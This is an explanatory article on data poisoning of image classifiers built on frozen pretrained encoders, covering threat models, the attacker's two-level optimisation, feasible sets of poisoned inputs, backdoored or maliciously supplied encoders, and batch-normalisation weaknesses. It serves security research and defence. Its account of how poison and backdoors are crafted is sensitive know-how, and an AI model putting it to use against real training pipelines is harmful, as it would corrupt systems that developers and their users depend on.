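# Data poisoning when part of the model is frozen: threat models, feasible sets and poisoned pretraining

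## Pretrained encoders, trainable heads and poisoned data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds bad examples or alters existing ones so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms.

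Much of the research since then has assumed that the victim trains a whole model on the tampered data. Many developers now instead download a large network that someone else has already trained, freeze some or all of its weights (the internal numbers that training would otherwise change), and train the rest of the model on a smaller dataset. An attacker who can reach only the smaller dataset cannot change the frozen weights, but the frozen part still computes all of the trainable part's inputs, and its weaknesses remain.

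### The encoder and the head

The network's encoder, written φ, turns an input into a list of numbers called features. Its head, written W (or w when there are only two classes), turns the features into a prediction and is usually a single linear layer.

One case in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, as the encoder and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, as the data. Each photograph has 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the encoder takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs 512 features. For each class, the head computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 features plus a constant, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The head therefore has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 trainable numbers, compared with roughly 11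 million numbers in the encoder.

The encoder maps each photograph to a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the head separates the classes with flat boundaries. If the encoder is frozen, training moves the boundaries but none of the points, whether they represent photographs in the training set or ones the system will classify later.

Lu and colleagues took an encoder pretrained on the CIFAR-10 photographs without their labels and trained a head on the 50,000 labelled training images. The model classified 89.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They also trained a head on the 2,048 features of a larger encoder, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which is a much bigger photograph collection. That head reached 93.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

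### Where the features come from

Both encoders were pretrained with contrastive learning, which needs no human labels. Each photograph is altered in two ways, for instance by cropping it differently or shifting its colours. The training loss falls when the encoder gives the two versions similar features, and rises when either version's features are similar to those of a different photograph. The usual loss, InfoNCE, measures how well the features of one version can be used to pick out its partner from among the other images in the batch. Without the comparison with other images, an encoder could score perfectly by giving every photograph the same features. CLIP, a widely used model, applies contrastive learning to images and their captions. Contrastive learning is one of several families of self-supervised pretraining, in which the training targets come from the data itself. Another family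 hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A third, self-distillation, trains a "student" network to match a "teacher" network's output on different crops of the same image.

The pretraining collection can grow very large because nobody has to label it. DINOv3, a family of image encoders from Meta, learned by self-distillation from 1.7 billion images, according to *DinoDental* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on dental images. No person can look through that many images, which makes the resulting encoders harder to trust.

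### Three ways to adapt an encoder, and why people freeze it

Tang and colleagues compared the three common ways to adapt a pretrained encoder to a new task. The first trains only the head. The second adds small trainable modules and leaves the original weights unchanged; low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the best-known version. The third updates all the weights, starting from their pretrained values.

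Authors use "fine-tuning" to mean different things. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses it for training a classifier on top of a frozen encoder. Lu and colleagues use it more narrowly, for training a head on the same dataset used for pretraining, and call training a head on a new dataset "transfer learning". Elsewhere it often means updating every weight. A claim that an attack "works against fine-tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights were updated.

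Cost is the plainest reason to freeze. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, point out that a single pass through a frozen encoder can serve several tasks at once, each with its own head. The savings begin during training. In *CanViT* (2026), the researchers computed the features of their training images once, saved them to disk and trained heads on the saved numbers, without running the encoder again. The difference in size can be extreme. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head of about 2.1 million weights on top of a frozen encoder with 7 billion, so training touched about 0.03% of the whole. (That head had more than one layer. "Usually linear" is a habit of the field and not a rule.)

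Labels are often scarce as well. Dental X-rays need an expert to annotate them, and early decay is ambiguous even to experts. One dataset that Tang and colleagues used has 1,317 images, labelled by which wisdom teeth are present. Frozen encoders are well suited to such small datasets, but these datasets are also easy to poison, because a few dozen bad examples make up a noticeable share of the data.

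People also freeze encoders for stability. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that updating every weight can damage good pretrained features, making the model do worse on data unlike its training set than if only the head had been trained. *SegDINO* (2025), which outlines objects in medical and natural images, freezes its encoder partly to keep training stable.

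Frozen features, however, cannot adjust to the new task, so updating all the weights tends to give higher accuracy on test data that resembles the training data. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with clean data, updating all the weights of the pretrained ResNet-18 gave 95.22% accuracy, about 5.5 points more than training the head alone. For the ImageNet encoder the gap was about 2 points. A developer who freezes an encoder purely as a defence against poisoning should expect to lose a similar amount of accuracy, at least on a benchmark like this one.

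### What a poisoner may want

Attackers differ in the errors they are after, and the literature sorts them into three groups.

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it leaves the victim without a usable model. In an early example, researchers added spam full of words common in legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. The weakness of such an attack is that anyone who measures accuracy on clean data will usually notice it.

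A targeted attack changes the model's predictions on particular test inputs that the attacker picked in advance and leaves its other predictions alone. For example, the model might classify one specific photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Overall accuracy barely changes, so the usual accuracy check does not reveal the attack.

In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and later to any input they want the model to get wrong. As *Witches' Brew* (2020) explains, this requires more access, because the attacker must also be able to alter inputs at test time. However, the attacker does not need to know in advance which inputs those will be.

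Cinà and colleagues found that researchers had tried targeted and backdoor attacks on heads over fixed features, but had proposed indiscriminate attacks only for models trained from scratch, although nothing in principle limited them to that case. Two years later, Lu and colleagues studied indiscriminate attacks on heads over fixed features. The evidence on lost overall accuracy is therefore newer and more limited than the evidence on single misclassified images.

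In clean-label poisoning, each poisoned example carries a label that looks correct to a person. NIST regards this as a realistic assumption because the attacker often supplies the data while someone else labels it. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus tools then label it. An attacker who controls the labels can carry out a targeted attack almost trivially by inserting a few mislabelled examples for the model to learn, so most research on targeted attacks assumes clean labels. Keeping the original label doesn't always make an example clean-label, however. If an attacker distorts a picture of a frog until nobody can recognise it, a person checking the data would hardly call the label "frog" correct.

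### How much poison

The poison ratio ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. If an attacker adds 1,500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 clean ones, then ε = 1,500 / 50,000 = 0.03. The poisoned share of the whole training set, λ = ε / (1 + ε), is slightly smaller because the total includes the poisoned examples. Here λ = 1,500 / 51,500, or about 0.029.

The ratio of poisoned to clean examples, ε, is close to the poisoned fraction of the whole training set only when ε is small. At ε = 1, half of the training set is poison. Lu and colleagues write ε = ∞ when the attacker alters every training example, leaving no clean ones. Cinà and colleagues doubt that attackers can often control a substantial fraction of the data, since it typically comes from many sources. Results at a few per cent are therefore a better guide to practical danger than results at ε =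 1, which are mainly useful for learning the limits of poisoning attacks.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The defender and the attacker each solve an optimisation problem, and one sits inside the other. The defender, who suspects nothing, picks the head that gives the lowest training loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker anticipates this, and picks the poison for which the resulting head does worst on clean data. Write μ for the clean training data, ν for the poison, and μ′ for clean examples outside the training set. Let L be the total loss over a set of examples, with their labels included. For an indiscriminate attack on a frozen encoder, the problem in Lu and colleagues' paper then becomes:

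max over ν ∈ Γ of L(φ(μ′); W\*), where W\* ∈ arg min over W of [ L(φ(μ); W) + L(φ(ν); W) ]

The part before "where" is the attacker's goal, and the part after it is the defender's training, which produces the head W\*. Γ is the feasible set, the examples the attacker is allowed to use.

The encoder φ is applied to all the data, but it is frozen, so the defender minimises over W alone. Poison can therefore affect the model only through φ(ν), the features of the poisoned images, and can change only the position of the decision boundaries. In end-to-end training, the defender would minimise over φ as well, and poison could shift the features of every image, including clean ones.

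Attacks with other aims need a different outer objective. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that in a targeted attack, the attacker minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it, using the chosen inputs with wrong labels treated as correct. Cinà and colleagues add a term that keeps the loss on clean data low to hide the damage. Their backdoor version is the same except that the chosen inputs carry the trigger.

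This problem is hard to solve because the poison ν affects the attacker's loss only through W\*. If W is held fixed, the gradient of that loss with respect to the poison is zero, so the attacker can't simply nudge each poisoned image in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker has to work out how changing the poison would change the trained head. Researchers can solve the inner problem exactly for some simple classical models, but they mostly use approximations for deep networks trained end to end. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), another survey, describes the remaining poisoning methods as heuristics for the same two-level problem.

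Freezing the encoder makes the inner problem easier for the attacker. In the ResNet-18 case, it shrinks from millions of weights to 5,130. With a linear head and the usual cross-entropy loss, it is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution and its outcome is comparatively predictable. Finding an acceptable image that φ maps to the desired features remains hard, even if the attacker knows exactly which 512 feature values would do the most harm.

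The harm possible in practice then depends on three things. The first is what the attacker controls, which may be only some of the examples used to train the head, or also labels, test inputs or the encoder itself. The second is which poison is possible, given that Γ holds images and not features. The third is whether someone poisoned the pretraining data, so that φ was compromised before the developer downloaded it. Lu and colleagues set this last possibility aside by assuming a trustworthy encoder. Cinà and colleagues instead describe the usual situation as one where the developer downloads the pretrained model from an untrusted source.

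## What an attacker controls when part of the network is frozen

Suppose two developers download the same ResNet-18 encoder and collect the same 51,500 labelled images, of which an attacker has poisoned 1,500. One developer freezes the encoder and trains only a head, so the poison can change 5,130 parameters. The other updates every weight, so the same poison can change about 11 million.

A data poisoner changes training examples and affects parameters only through the developer's training procedure, so the poisoned examples can change only the parameters that the procedure updates. When a paper describes an attacker as restricted to part of the model, the restriction comes from the developer's choice of what to train, and the attacker may not know about it.

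With D for the pretraining data, and μ and ν for the clean and poisoned downstream data as before, the stages are:

Pretraining: φ = Pretrain(D)

Downstream training with a frozen encoder: W\* = Train(φ(μ), φ(ν))

Downstream training end to end: (φ′, W\*) = Train(μ, ν), starting from φ

An attacker who can change D, unlike one who can change only ν, alters the encoder even if the developer later freezes it. The altered encoder in turn changes W\*.

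The number of trainable parameters does not reliably indicate how much damage poisoning can do. Every prediction passes through the head, so a head that adds a large enough constant to the "frog" score would classify every picture as a frog, however good the encoder. The attacker has to find acceptable training images that produce such a head, which is the difficult part.

### The four parts of the threat model

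A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and what they know. For a partly frozen network, it must specify the stage at which the attacker tampers with data, which parameters change in response, what the attacker knows, and what changes they can make to the data.

Pretraining data and downstream data usually come from different places. Anyone can post an image that a web crawler later collects, whereas a hospital keeps its labelled X-rays on its own machines. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. The barrier is lower than it sounds, because roughly two in five of those with inaccessible data took at least some of it from public sources, where an attacker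 could have tampered with it before collection. (The respondents volunteered, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America, so the percentages are only a rough guide.)

The training stage and the developer's settings determine which parameters the poisoned data can affect, from the head alone to every weight in the network.

An attacker can know any of three things without knowing the others: the encoder's weights, the clean data and the training recipe. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge "white-box", one with little or none "black-box", and anything in between "gray-box". One of its gray-box examples is an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Someone who has downloaded the same public encoder as the victim comes close to that.

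The attacker's control also depends on how the developer trains the head. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide to the software library Keras, describes two methods. The developer can record the encoder's features once and train on those, or run the encoder again in every pass on randomly flipped and rotated images. If the features are recorded, a poisoned image contributes a single feature vector, which the attacker can compute in advance. Random flips and rotations change that vector slightly in each pass, so the attacker needs an image that works on average.

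The possible changes to the data depend on whether the attacker adds examples or alters existing ones, how many they add or alter, whether they also set the labels, and how odd the examples may look. Researchers have tended to assume that this number is large. Grosse and colleagues found that, of 16 poisoning papers tabulated by Cinà and colleagues, 13 assumed an attacker who tampers with 10–30% of the training data and the other three assumed more. Among the practitioners in the survey, public sources usually supplied either none of the data or a large share of it, so the range that researchers study most was the least common in practice.

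### The reference case and its assumptions

Lu and colleagues give the clearest worked example of data poisoning against a frozen encoder. Their attacker adds poisoned images to the downstream data, either directly or by leaving them online for someone to scrape. They assume the encoder is trustworthy, and because it is frozen, the poison changes only the head. The attacker knows the clean training data, the encoder's weights and the training procedure, and wants to lower test accuracy. Each poisoned image keeps the label of the clean image it was made from, and some of the experiments also limit how much the pixels may change.

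An attacker could plausibly know the encoder's weights. Lu and colleagues used weights that the developers of MoCo v3, a contrastive-learning method, had posted on GitHub for the larger of their two encoders, and an attacker can download the same file. Finding out which file the victim chose is harder, and researchers disagree about whether to assume that the attacker knows. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, a study of backdoors in encoders and downstream data, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assume that a data poisoner knows neither the encoder's architecture nor its weights.

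One measurement suggests that an attacker who guesses the encoder wrong could lose much of the poison's effect. In *SaTML Rebuttal*, their replies to the paper's reviewers, Lu and colleagues took poison they had made against the ResNet-18 encoder, where it lowered accuracy by 29.54 points, and used it to train a head on a pretrained ResNet-50, where it lowered accuracy by 6.23 points, nearly four-fifths less. But this was a single test, and the poisoned images had no limits on their pixel values and looked like noise, so more normal-looking poison might carry over better or worse. An attacker could also improve the odds by guessing from the short list of popular encoders.

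Knowledge of the clean data is a stronger assumption. Lu and colleagues' most effective methods need it mainly to compute the gradient of the clean data's loss at the bad head the attacker wants. The poison has to cancel this gradient for training to settle at that head. The gradient has one entry for each number in the head and is, up to a scale factor, an average over the clean examples. An attacker could therefore estimate it from a sample of similar images, and more accurately from a larger sample. This may be quite easy for everyday photographs but impossible for a hospital's private X-rays.

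The training recipe matters less in this case because the head's training problem is convex, so different sensible optimisers reach nearly the same solution if the developer runs them for long enough.

NIST studies white-box attackers mainly because they show the worst case, and Lu and colleagues' results are best read as a worst case. These results are closest to reality for a developer who applies a well-known encoder to familiar kinds of images.

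### Five cases

The problem changes with the data that the attacker can reach and with what the developer freezes.

| Case | What the attacker changes | What responds | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned downstream data, trusted frozen encoder | Some downstream examples | The head only | A contributor to a labelled dataset |
| Poisoned downstream data, trainable encoder | Some downstream examples | The head and the encoder | The same contributor |
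| Poisoned pretraining data, encoder frozen later | Some pretraining examples | The encoder during pretraining, then the head through its features | Someone who posts images that a crawler collects |
| Both stages poisoned | Examples in both datasets | The encoder during pretraining, then the head through the features and the downstream poison | One supplier of both datasets, or two unrelated attackers |
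| Weights supplied by the attacker | The encoder's parameters, directly | The head, through the encoder's features | A dishonest provider, or someone who re-uploads an altered copy |

Zhang and colleagues list three ways for an attacker to get a backdoor into an encoder. A dishonest provider can build it in and distribute the result. A third party can take a clean encoder, train a backdoor into it and upload it to a platform such as Hugging Face. Or someone can contribute poisoned examples to another organisation's pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues call all three encoder poisoning, but the attacker's power differs a good deal between them. Someone who contributes images can only obtain encoders that result from training on a mostly clean collection, whereas someone who distributes the weights can set them to any values, including ones that no plausible dataset would produce, and can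 test the encoder before releasing it. Evidence that a malicious provider can plant a backdoor therefore doesn't establish that someone could plant one by putting a few poisoned images on the web.

Attacks can also target both the encoder and the downstream data. Zhang and colleagues consider a dishonest service that supplies both, with the same trigger in each. If the developer cleans only one, the backdoor may survive in the other. They also consider two independent attackers with different triggers and target classes.

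### Edited weights and altered test inputs

NIST separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the parameters. Supplying a bad encoder is model poisoning, and so is breaking into a developer's server and overwriting the weights, a form of parameter corruption. Freezing protects against neither, because it only stops the developer's own optimiser from updating the weights and doesn't prevent anyone else from changing the file.

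Parameter corruption also appears in papers on data poisoning, which can be confusing. Lu and colleagues use a corruption method to overwrite the head in the attacker's own copy of the model, but only to find harmful values, called target parameters. The attacker then needs poisoned data that leads the victim's training to those values. The accuracy of the corrupted head shows roughly how much harm the poison could do if it succeeded completely. When a results table lists the corruption method beside the poisoning attacks, its row therefore gives an approximate upper limit on the harm they could do, measured without poisoning any data.

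*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by whether they can reach the training data, the weights, the adapters (small add-on modules) that people share online, or a company's fine-tuning service. A malicious adapter reverses the usual supplied-weights case, because the large frozen model can be genuine while the attacker supplies the small part added to it. A fine-tuning service gives its customers no direct access to the weights, so a hostile customer is a data poisoner, but an unusually strong one who may write the entire dataset.

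An adversarial input is a test input altered to make a trained model get it wrong. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so predictions on other people's inputs normally stay the same. A developer who freezes a public encoder inherits any weaknesses it has to such inputs, even if every training example was clean.

### Hard cases

In some systems it is less obvious what training updates and what it leaves alone.

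#### Batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation layers, common in image networks such as ResNets, rescale each channel of their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, a layer computes both from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of them. After training, it normally uses the stored averages. Gradient descent does not update these averages, so they may still change when a developer switches off gradients for the whole encoder.

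Whether a batch-normalisation layer's averages keep updating after the layer is frozen depends on the software. In Keras, fchollet explains, freezing the layer also stops the averages from updating. It didn't before version 2.1.3, according to Datumbox's blog post *The Batch Normalization layer of Keras is broken*. In PyTorch, which Lu and colleagues used, switching off gradients does not stop the averages from updating, so the developer also has to put the layer into evaluation mode.

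For example, suppose that one channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and that a batch contains 97 clean images and 3 poisoned ones with a value of 100. The batch mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation about 17. A clean image with a value of 1 is then normalized to (1 − 3) / 17, or about −0.12, instead of 1. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next step, so this image would lose the feature even though no trained weight had changed. If enough such batches enter the running averages, the features of every later image shift too.

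In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited the same weakness in systems that recompute the mean and standard deviation from each batch of test images. Some of these systems adapt nothing else. With malicious images making up 5% of the batch, targeted attacks made the model assign a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered image more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The attacker knew the model's weights and could see the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues distinguish this attack from data poisoning because the attacker needs only unlabelled test images. It also differs from ordinary evasion, because the attacker doesn't alter the image that the model misclassifies.

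*MedBN* (2024) proposes defending such systems by replacing the batch mean with the median. In the made-up example, the median stays close to 0, so the clean image's feature stays positive. The defence is only partial there, because the standard version still averages the squared distances from the median, so the three extreme values would shrink the feature from 1 to about 0.06.

#### A classifier with no training

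A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no optimiser. The developer runs the frozen encoder over the labelled images, stores the features with their labels, and gives each new image the label of the closest stored point. A poisoned example takes effect as soon as it is stored, and any new image closer to it than to every other stored point gets its label. It doesn't affect other images, whereas adding one example to a linear head's training set can shift the boundaries slightly everywhere. If the classifier instead takes a vote among the five nearest neighbours, the attacker needs three poisoned points among the five to be sure of winning.

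The definition of data poisoning covers attacks on both batch normalisation and nearest neighbours if "parameters that training updates" includes every stored value that the developer's procedure computes from the data, with or without gradients. A developer who wants to know what downstream poison can reach should compare everything the system saves before and after training, because a list of layers marked as frozen can miss some of the values that change.

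#### Freezing for part of the training

Many developers freeze the encoder only at first. fchollet recommends training the head until it converges, then unfreezing the encoder and training everything at a very low learning rate. A new head starts from random values, so training it together with the encoder from the start would cause large updates that destroy the encoder's features. In the guide's cat-versus-dog example, training updates 2,049 parameters at first and 20,809,001 after unfreezing. The remaining 54,528 are batch-normalisation statistics, which the developer keeps fixed.

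Poison that stays in the dataset throughout can therefore affect the encoder, so this schedule belongs with the trainable-encoder case. The attacker has to allow for the fact that an image whose features do harm in the original encoder may have different features once the encoder starts training. *SaTML Rebuttal* makes the related point that an attacker cannot choose fixed target features for an encoder that is still training. At a very low learning rate, though, the encoder may change too little to spoil the attack.

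#### One dataset for both stages

Lu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained the head on the same dataset. When both stages share a dataset, the attacker's timing determines whether poison affects one stage or both. In these experiments, the poison was added after the encoder had been pretrained on clean images, so it affected only the head.

A reviewer doubted that this would happen in practice. *SaTML Rebuttal* answers with the example of a surveillance system. The operator pretrains an encoder on existing footage, trains a head on labelled clips, and keeps adding more clips. An attacker then contaminates some of the new ones. This is a reasonable example of the order the experiments assume, in which the encoder is pretrained before the attacker acts. If the attacker had altered the footage before pretraining, the same tampering would have reached both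 the encoder and the head.

Contrastive pretraining on images does not use labels, so a false label in a shared dataset can affect only the head, while altered pixels can affect both pretraining and the head.

### Why "frozen" means neither "trustworthy" nor "secret"

Some common security claims about frozen encoders depend on where the encoder came from or who else has a copy. We can't infer either from the fact that the encoder is frozen, which only means that the optimiser doesn't update its weights during one stage of training.

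Checking all the downstream data ensures that a model is safe only if the encoder was sound to begin with. Comparing checksums can confirm that the developer has the same file that the provider released. This would expose an altered copy uploaded by a third party, but not a dishonest provider or an honest one whose pretraining data somebody had poisoned.

Freezing the encoder limits what an attacker can do by poisoning downstream data, but it doesn't protect against earlier attacks. If the encoder already has a backdoor, freezing preserves it. Training the head on clean data might give the affected features little weight, but it cannot repair them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that almost all existing backdoor defences assume the defender can train the whole network, which people who freeze an encoder because they lack computing power cannot do.

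Other claims assume secrecy, for example that attackers cannot design effective poison because the company has never released its model. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 75.5% of respondents said their model was not accessible, and 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models. These figures add up to 123.6%, so at least 23.6% of respondents gave both answers. Not all of those third-party models will have been public or frozen, but where they were, the private part of the model may be tiny. In the Keras example, the head holds about 0.01% of the model's parameters, and anyone can download the rest. An attacker could train their own head on similar images and closely imitate the private model.

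Freezing a downloaded encoder gives the attacker more accurate knowledge of the model, because the public copy stays identical to the one in use. The attacker can then compute the exact features of any candidate poison before submitting it. If the developer instead updates all of the encoder's weights, the public copy gradually stops matching. A company that pretrains its own encoder on private images and never releases it has some secrecy, but that secrecy doesn't come from freezing. Tests of how well a model with a frozen public encoder resists poisoning should assume that the attacker has the encoder.

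## Which poisoned examples are allowed: inputs, features and the encoder between them

An attacker may know which features would damage the head most, but they still have to submit an input that the developer's system will accept, such as a photograph, an email or an X-ray. The feasible set Γ contains every labeled example the attacker may submit.

### The usual limits

The loosest limit on a poisoned example is that it must fit the data format. Pixel values in an ordinary image file must stay within a fixed range, which developers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1, and word counts in a document must be whole numbers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, kept word counts whole in their attacks on text classifiers.

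The range limit can greatly reduce the damage from poisoning. When Lu and colleagues left it out, the pixel values in their poison for the ResNet-18 encoder were about 100 times larger than normal at ε = 0.03, and about 5 times larger at ε = 1. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, measured the effect of the range by itself. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, added 3% poison, and let the poisoned pixels range from 0 to c instead of from 0 to 1. Poisoning raised the error by 2.4 percentage points at c = 1, 7.8 at c = 5 and 15.6 at c = 10. The experiment is hypothetical, since images with values above 1 are invalid, but the clean data stayed the same throughout, so the wider range accounts for the extra damage.

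A tighter limit keeps each poisoned image close to a clean one. Some attackers set a maximum distance. Lu and colleagues instead added a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the clean image, which discourages large changes without ruling them out. At two weaker penalty settings, the poisoned images had values about 3 and 5.5 times the normal size, and a person could easily pick them out.

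Distance only approximates visual similarity. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves it a distance of about 1.66 and is hard to see, while turning a single black pixel white moves it about 1.73 and leaves an obvious dot.

The developer may also filter out examples that a numerical score flags as unusual. Koh and colleagues studied automatic filters because large datasets are impractical for people to inspect. Poison that passes such a filter may therefore still look odd to an expert.

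### Sets of points and sets of distributions

Papers define the feasible set in two ways. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) defines it over points, so each example is either allowed or forbidden. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) defines it over whole batches of poison, treated as probability distributions. The set might include every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the clean data. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the average distance that the clean examples would have to move to turn into the poison.

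These definitions can allow quite different poisoned examples. If no point may move more than 0.1, every poisoned example stays close to a clean one. If only the average movement is limited to 0.1, one example in a hundred can move by 10 if the rest don't move.

The choice also affects whether the attacker's problem is convex. Gradient cancelling, the search for poison that cancels the clean data's gradient at the target parameters, means minimising

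½ ‖g(μ) + ε g(ν)‖²

where g is the average gradient over a set of examples. If an attacker mixes two batches of poison half and half, the mixture's average gradient is exactly halfway between theirs. The problem is therefore convex whenever Γ is a convex set of distributions, however complicated the encoder is.

Solving this version requires choosing a weight for every possible image, so in practice Lu, Kamath and Yu instead fix the number of poisoned examples and adjust their pixel values, moving any values that leave the valid range back into it. The gradient depends on the pixels in a complicated way, so this second problem is generally not convex and the search can stop at a poor solution.

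Γ can fail to be convex even over distributions. If a fixed rule allows or forbids each point separately, any mixture of two allowed batches is also allowed. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that this can fail when the poison influences the filter. Suppose a filter discards every point more than 10 away from the average of the data. There are 72 clean points, which average 0, and the attacker adds 24 points at 12. The average moves to 3, so the poison is only 9 away and passes. By symmetry, 24 points at −12 would pass too. But an equal mixture of the two batches, with 12 points at 12 and 12 at −12, leaves the average at 0, so the filter discards all 24.

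### From images to features

Because the head receives only features, the set that counts is the feature image of Γ:

φ(Γ) = { (φ(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ Γ }

Two poisoned images with the same features and the same label have the same effect on the head, no matter how different they look.

With a frozen encoder, φ(Γ) stays the same throughout training, but in end-to-end training it keeps changing. For example, an image labelled "frog" might start with features close to those of trucks, and training on that label could then pull its features towards those of frogs, undoing the attacker's work.

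Lu, Kamath and Yu note that their results for linear models carry over to a fixed encoder if one replaces x with φ(x). If the encoder is still learning, the attacker must cancel the head's gradient at the target parameters, as with a fixed encoder, and must also cancel the encoder's gradient there.

Even when Γ is simple, φ(Γ) can have an awkward shape. Suppose an image is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs the features (x, x²). Then φ(Γ) is a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, but no image has the features (1, 0). Nor does any image have the features (0.5, 0.5), which lie halfway between the ends of the curve.

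### Three attackers

The most powerful attacker can insert any feature vector into the training data. Lu and colleagues computed poisoned features as an intermediate step, but caution that injecting them directly may not be realistic. An attacker would need, for example, to tamper with the developer's stored features, which requires different access from contributing a photograph.

A more limited attacker may insert any vector inside a box or ball in feature space. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate trucks from ships using the features of pretrained networks. For each feature, they let the poison take any value between the lowest and highest in the clean images. This constraint represents a developer who has some trusted examples and rejects anything outside their range.

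The last attacker must submit acceptable inputs, so it can use only the features in φ(Γ). This is the only realistic case of data poisoning. The other two are still useful because an attacker with more options can do at least as much harm, so the most harm possible with unrestricted vectors is an upper bound on the most harm possible with real images. A box also gives an upper bound if it contains φ(Γ). A box drawn around the features of clean images may not contain φ(Γ), since a poisoned image could have a feature value outside the clean range. In that case, the bound holds only if the developer discards any example whose features fall outside the box.

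These bounds concern the best possible attack, while experiments report the best attack that researchers managed to find. In Suya and colleagues' tests on Enron, a collection of legitimate and spam emails, several attacks did worse with more poison, which an optimal attack wouldn't do under the mild conditions of their theorem. A poor result for an attacker who can insert any vector may therefore reflect a poor search, and it doesn't prove that real images are harmless. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, however, directly inserted features did much more damage than normal-looking images.

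### Features that no image produces

Many encoders, including standard ResNets, produce features that can't be negative, because a late step called a ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This restricts what a poisoned example can do to the head. With the cross-entropy loss, an example with features z and the label "frog" contributes

(p − 1) z

to the gradient for the frog weights, where p is the probability that the head currently gives to "frog". Since p − 1 is negative and training moves against the gradient, the example raises each frog weight in proportion to the matching feature. If no feature is negative, the example can't directly lower any frog weight.

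An attacker who could insert any feature vector could set one feature to −3 and use an example labelled "frog" to lower that feature's frog weight. An attacker limited to images would need an example with another label to lower that weight. In a clean-label attack, the image must also appear to match that label.

Other encoders scale every feature vector to length one, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). A poisoned image therefore can't gain influence through larger features. With two classes, labelled y = 0 or 1, and the cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient for the weights is (p − y) z, where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and z is the feature vector. If z has length one, the gradient's length is at most one. If the features are also non-negative, no two feature vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart, so the attacker can't place poison directly opposite a class.

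These limits also depend on how the developer processes the features between the encoder and the head. For example, subtracting each feature's average, a common step before training a linear model, makes negative values possible again.

### Why a chosen feature vector is hard to hit

Lu and colleagues found it difficult to give an image arbitrary features without changing it much, even though research on adversarial inputs has shown that tiny changes to an image can move its features a long way. They called the result potentially "counterintuitive and surprising" and left it for further study.

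At ε = 0.03, their target features were only slightly larger than normal. In one approach, the researchers kept the encoder frozen and trained a decoder, a network that turns features back into an image. The decoder alone lost the images' detailed structure, so they added skip connections, which pass intermediate results from a clean image straight to the decoder. The images became sharp, but information from the clean image now largely determined them. When the researchers ran these images back through the encoder, the squared distance between the resulting features and the targets was about 150, where an exact match would give zero.

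A shortage of adjustable numbers doesn't explain this, since a CIFAR-10 image has six times as many values as the ResNet-18 encoder has features.

One possible explanation is that the encoder is very sensitive to some changes and barely sensitive to others. For a small change δ to an image x,

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is a table showing how fast each feature changes with each pixel value. Here it has 512 rows and 3,072 columns. Mathematically, J can be broken down into separate directions of change in the image, each of which moves the features in its own direction. The sensitivity of a direction is the distance that the features move for each unit of change in the image.

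Suppose two of these directions have sensitivities of 10 and 0.1. Moving the features by 5 in the first direction requires an image change of 5 / 10 = 0.5, while moving them by only 1 in the second requires a change of 1 / 0.1 = 10. Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, the first change alters each value by about 0.009, which nobody would notice, and the second alters each by about 0.18, nearly a fifth of the range.

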